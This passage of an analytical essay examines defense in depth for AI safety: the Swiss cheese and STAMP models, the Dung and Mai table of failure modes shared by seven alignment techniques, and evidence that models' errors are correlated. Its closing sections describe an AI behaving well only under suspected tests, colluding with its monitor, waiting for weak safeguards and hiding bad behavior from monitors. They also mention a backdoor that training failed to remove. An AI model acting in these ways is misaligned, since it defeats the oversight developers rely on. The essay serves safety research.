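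### Leveson's alternative and the reply to it

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from the idea that safety is a property of a whole system and cannot be found by examining its parts separately. A very reliable system may still be unsafe. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Each level of an organization has to keep the level below within safe limits, and it needs accurate information about that level to do so.

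A STAMP analyst assessing an AI watchdog would ask not only how often it catches misbehavior, but also who receives the alarm and whether that person can shut down the monitored AI. The analyst would also ask whether anyone updates the watchdog when the AI changes, and whether a launch date is making managers less willing to listen. STAMP explains major accidents by systems' tendency to migrate toward higher risk, rather than by random events that happen to coincide. For example, competition may lead employees to skip checks, with no bad results at first. Several layers may weaken together in this way.

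In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) compares the Swiss cheese model to dominoes and objects that it overemphasizes human error and apparently has no place for design errors. She adds that software can't fail the way a valve can, because it does exactly what its instructions specify. When software causes harm, she argues, the mistake must be in the design or the requirements, and she doubts that a simple barrier can guard against such mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons for AI from past disasters, also describes Swiss cheese as an older model that safety science has moved beyond, because it treats failure as random.

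Some of this does not apply to Reason's own version. He recognized that one circumstance could open several holes at once, and his latent conditions include the decisions of designers and managers. Hopkins accuses Leveson of attacking a straw man, the same charge she makes against another safety theorist in *Safety III*. Hopkins admits that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says this is "not the fault of the model". That is fair to Reason, but it is less help to an engineer who has multiplied the failure rates of three barriers on the assumption that they are independent.

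Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model more broadly, saying that critics look only at the simplified 2000 drawing and ignore Reason's other versions. A 1995 version described an accident as a loss of control and included feedback arrows, which are close to Leveson's own concerns, but Reason soon abandoned it and hardly anyone has used it since. They consider the model systemic because it includes senior decision makers, whose influence it shows more clearly than some rival diagrams do. They also value its simplicity because people with very different training can discuss the same picture.

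They also suspect commercial motives. Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting company, and others who sold safety advice had reasons to replace a successful product with their own. This may help explain the tone of the dispute, but the critics could still be right, and Reason's side had a commercial interest too.

Hendrycks writes little about this defense in the textbook. He cites no source for the statement that the field considers these models outdated, and he cites only Leveson's introduction to STAMP for all three objections. More accurately, a prominent group of safety researchers considers them outdated.

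The chapter can still teach both views because they are useful for different jobs. Hendrycks credits component failure models with finding direct causes and suggesting specific remedies, and systemic models with covering interactions, feedback and human factors that component models tend to overlook. A developer can use the Swiss cheese model to identify the defenses that keep a would-be poisoner from getting a working recipe. To find out why testers had only two days to look for weaknesses in those defenses, the developer must study deadlines and authority within the company. The chapter closes by combining the two approaches. It recommends the eight design principles as a good first step, but tells designers to choose defenses that suit the system and to avoid too much complexity.

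The two views conflict over safety culture. In the chapter's Swiss cheese figure, as in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, safety culture is one slice among several. Eleven pages later, the textbook describes it as a systemic factor that influences the safety of the entire organization. If the later description is right, a good safety culture does not simply add another independent nine of reliability.

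## Whether several imperfect techniques are enough

If one condition, such as a poor safety culture, can weaken every safeguard at once, nobody can judge a system's safety by counting its layers. This is a problem for the main argument for layering in AI safety, which Dung and Mai set out most fully. It has three premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would be so harmful that protection against it must be extremely reliable.
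2. No known technique is that reliable.
3. Several techniques together can be, if their failures are sufficiently independent.

Developers should therefore combine techniques instead of relying on the best one.

The first premise sets a high standard. Hendrycks describes the goal as making AI safer, not solving the alignment problem. That is a sensible way to choose research projects, because a technique that prevents some disasters is worth having even if it doesn't prevent others. But several safeguards together can make AI much safer than any one of them would and still not make it safe enough.

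There is good evidence for the second premise. The November 2025 update of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7 percent, so a safeguard that stops most single attacks may do little against a persistent attacker. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a model's backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Finally, the people who write safety code and the hardware that runs it can both fail.

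These last two examples also count against the third premise. The three training methods all failed on the same backdoor, and a company's safeguards may all depend on the same staff and computers.

Dung and Mai call the search for one extremely dependable technique the unitary model. It is appealing because an AI system with no tendency to cause harm would not need monitoring. They object that even a mathematical guarantee would leave failure modes. The formal definition of safety might omit some catastrophes, or the safe system might perform so poorly that companies would use a different one. This is a good reason not to rely on a single technique, but developers could still look for a highly dependable one and add a monitor if they found it.

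### Who endorses layering

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, no single intervention is likely to be the solution. The company says it borrows its layered approach from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. It trains models to follow safety values and resist attacks, then adds monitoring and information security.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two lines of defense against a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The first is to train an aligned model. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider and use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm it can do. Neel Nanda, a co-author, studies interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models. Dung and Mai cite Nanda's argument that interpretability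 is best thought of as one layer among several.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science written for governments, recommends the Swiss cheese model but warns that such methods are "unlikely to be sufficient on their own". It explains that layers help against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but are not generally enough for systemic risks, such as AI's effects on the labor market. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write more mildly in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that layers "may play less of a role" in addressing systemic risks.

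Neither caveat is about safeguards failing together. The 2026 edition describes defense in depth as "layers of independent safeguards", which assumes independence, the condition that most needs testing. Dung told Foom, a science journalism site, that there had "not been much systematic thinking" about what defense in depth means for AI.

### How much a shared cause matters

Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, the same as using only one of the ten.

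Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. As an illustration, suppose that three layers each fail 10 percent of the time, as in the textbook's example, and that a shared cause defeats all three 2 percent of the time. In the other 98 percent of cases, each layer fails with probability 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0816. If these remaining failures are independent, then

P(all fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

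This is about twenty times the 0.1 percent that full independence would give, and it reduces three nines of reliability to about 1.7. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the probability only from 2.05 to about 2.00 percent. Halving the shared cause would lower it to about 1.07 percent, even if each layer still failed 10 percent of the time overall. The developer would gain much more from reducing the shared cause than from adding layers, even ignoring the complexity that Perrow warned about.

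The same reasoning applies to the ten techniques. If a shared cause defeats them all 1 percent of the time, they are no better than the single technique. To claim a risk of one in ten billion, a developer would have to show that all shared causes together, including those nobody has thought of, are at least that rare. No developer can show this, so the figure only illustrates how much the risk would fall if the techniques failed independently.

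### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

In October 2025 Dung and Mai published what they believed was the first dedicated study of whether alignment techniques share failure modes. They chose seven techniques:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **RLAIF** replaces or supplements those ratings with ratings from an AI model that follows written principles.
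- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.
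- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

They assessed each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs, for example in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities improve in sudden jumps.
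- **Deception:** models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to undermine oversight.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalization:** a model learns the wrong lesson from alignment training, for example to behave well only in situations like those it trained on.

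In the table of their results, "yes" means that the condition is a failure mode of the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
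| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure modes. They are also cheap and easy to add to current training methods, so a company that combined the most convenient techniques would get much less protection than it might expect from their number.

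Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate may expose a deceptive model that representation engineering would miss, while representation engineering still works under four conditions that could make debate fail. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, although nobody had yet built debate into a highly capable general-purpose model. Both would still be vulnerable to dangerous generalization if combined. The paper's discussion section omits this vulnerability from its list of representation engineering's weaknesses.

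Dangerous generalization threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai expect to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong incentive not to use it. In Swiss cheese terms, every slice a company is likely to use has this same hole.

These judgments are theoretical, not experimental, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. According to the table, deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which weakens the paper's claim that it is among the techniques with the fewest. For Scientist AI, capability is marked as unclear in the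 table but described as a failure mode in the text.

Some of the categories are also so broad that they exaggerate the overlap between techniques. Under capability, RLHF fails when a model's work becomes too advanced for people to judge, while RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail when a new model is too far ahead of the one supervising it. Steady progress to superhuman ability could therefore make RLHF fail while the other two still work. But failures in separate columns may be connected, since a model that deceives its developers may also be more likely to collude.

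Techniques that share a failure mode don't always fail together. Suppose some condition gives each of three techniques a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. When the condition occurs, all three fail 12.5 percent of the time. That is far more than the 0.1 percent expected if each had its usual 10 percent failure rate.

Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, which they consider promising parts of a complete defense. Their study therefore does not fully support Foom's summary that companies' techniques do not satisfy defense in depth. OpenAI and Google DeepMind plan to use some of the safeguards that the study left out.

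The paper's most useful recommendation is that researchers should often favor a technique that fails in different conditions from existing ones, even if it fails more often. For example, suppose a company's current safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. A sophisticated monitor fails only 5 percent of the time, but always in cases the current safeguard also misses. A crude filter fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the current safeguard. Adding the monitor lowers the joint failure rate to 5 percent, but adding the filter lowers it to 3 percent.

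### Evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes

Many proposed layers use one AI model to check another, and researchers have measured how often different models fail together. In a classic experiment on ordinary software, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STAMP, tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), this happened because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence predicts.

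Better models may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes after adjusting for the agreement that accurate models would show by chance. The mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor with this bias would tend to approve mistakes similar to its own.

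It is less clear whether buying models from different companies helps. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, sharing a provider did not predict the kind of correlation that mattered. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Both studies link capability to shared errors, which is worrying for developers who plan to use their best models as monitors.

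Layers are more effective together when they work in different ways. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5 percent of the actions they should have blocked. Both judges missed the same 5.2 percent of these actions, whereas the figure would have been 1.1 percent if their errors were independent. The errors of a judge and a set of fixed rules were close to independent. But these studies mostly concern ordinary errors, and a model that deliberately evades its safeguards is a harder test.

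### An AI that makes the failures coincide

A capable AI with goals of its own could cause several safeguards to fail at once. It might behave well whenever it suspected a test, collude with the model monitoring it, or wait until every safeguard was weak. In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues describe the AI as the adversary in cases of misalignment, as the user is in cases of misuse.

Average failure rates are a poor guide to how often such an adversary would succeed. Suppose that one in every thousand actions available to an AI would get past all its safeguards. An AI that chose at random would get past them 0.1 percent of the time, but an AI that knew which action would work could choose it every time. More layers might still make such actions harder to find, or block them all, but the developer can't calculate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the layers' failure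 rates.

The rates may also be wrong because developers estimate them from tests. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were increasingly likely to recognize evaluations and behave differently in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes tests could make all its safeguards look better than they are, which would be another shared cause.

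One reply is that progress will be gradual enough for developers to learn from early failures. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI capabilities won't jump sharply if computing power and research effort grow gradually. They therefore plan for the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable AI. If each model is only somewhat better than the last at evading safeguards, its first attempts may be clumsy enough to catch. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of a model for long tasks after a series of incidents, turned the failures into tests, and rebuilt its safeguards around defense in depth.

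This reply is reasonable for models slightly ahead of today's. But the continuity that Shah and colleagues assume doesn't limit how fast AI improves. They think it plausible that AI will accelerate its own development, which would leave developers little time to repair safeguards between models. Developers can also learn only from failures they notice. Finally, a sudden jump in capability is a failure mode of several techniques in Dung and Mai's table, so those techniques may fail together if the continuity assumption is wrong.

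Another reply is that a deceptive AI can't easily defeat layers that work in very different ways. A model without access to a company's payment system can't transfer money directly, however well it hides its intentions. It would have to break into the system or persuade someone to help, and each of those steps gives other safeguards a chance to stop it. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping the people who attack the safeguards separate from those who build them, to avoid shared blind spots. They warn that using a monitor's alarms to train the model may teach it to hide bad behavior rather than behave better. The model would then appear safer, but the monitor would be less able to detect bad behavior.

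Keeping layers different will be harder once people can no longer check the AI's work themselves. Shah and colleagues expect to need AI for oversight at that point, and the most capable overseers may share many of the model's blind spots. A single dependable solution then becomes more attractive, because an AI with no goal of evading its safeguards won't search for their weaknesses. But developers would still need to verify that the solution had worked, and a test that the AI could recognize would not be enough.
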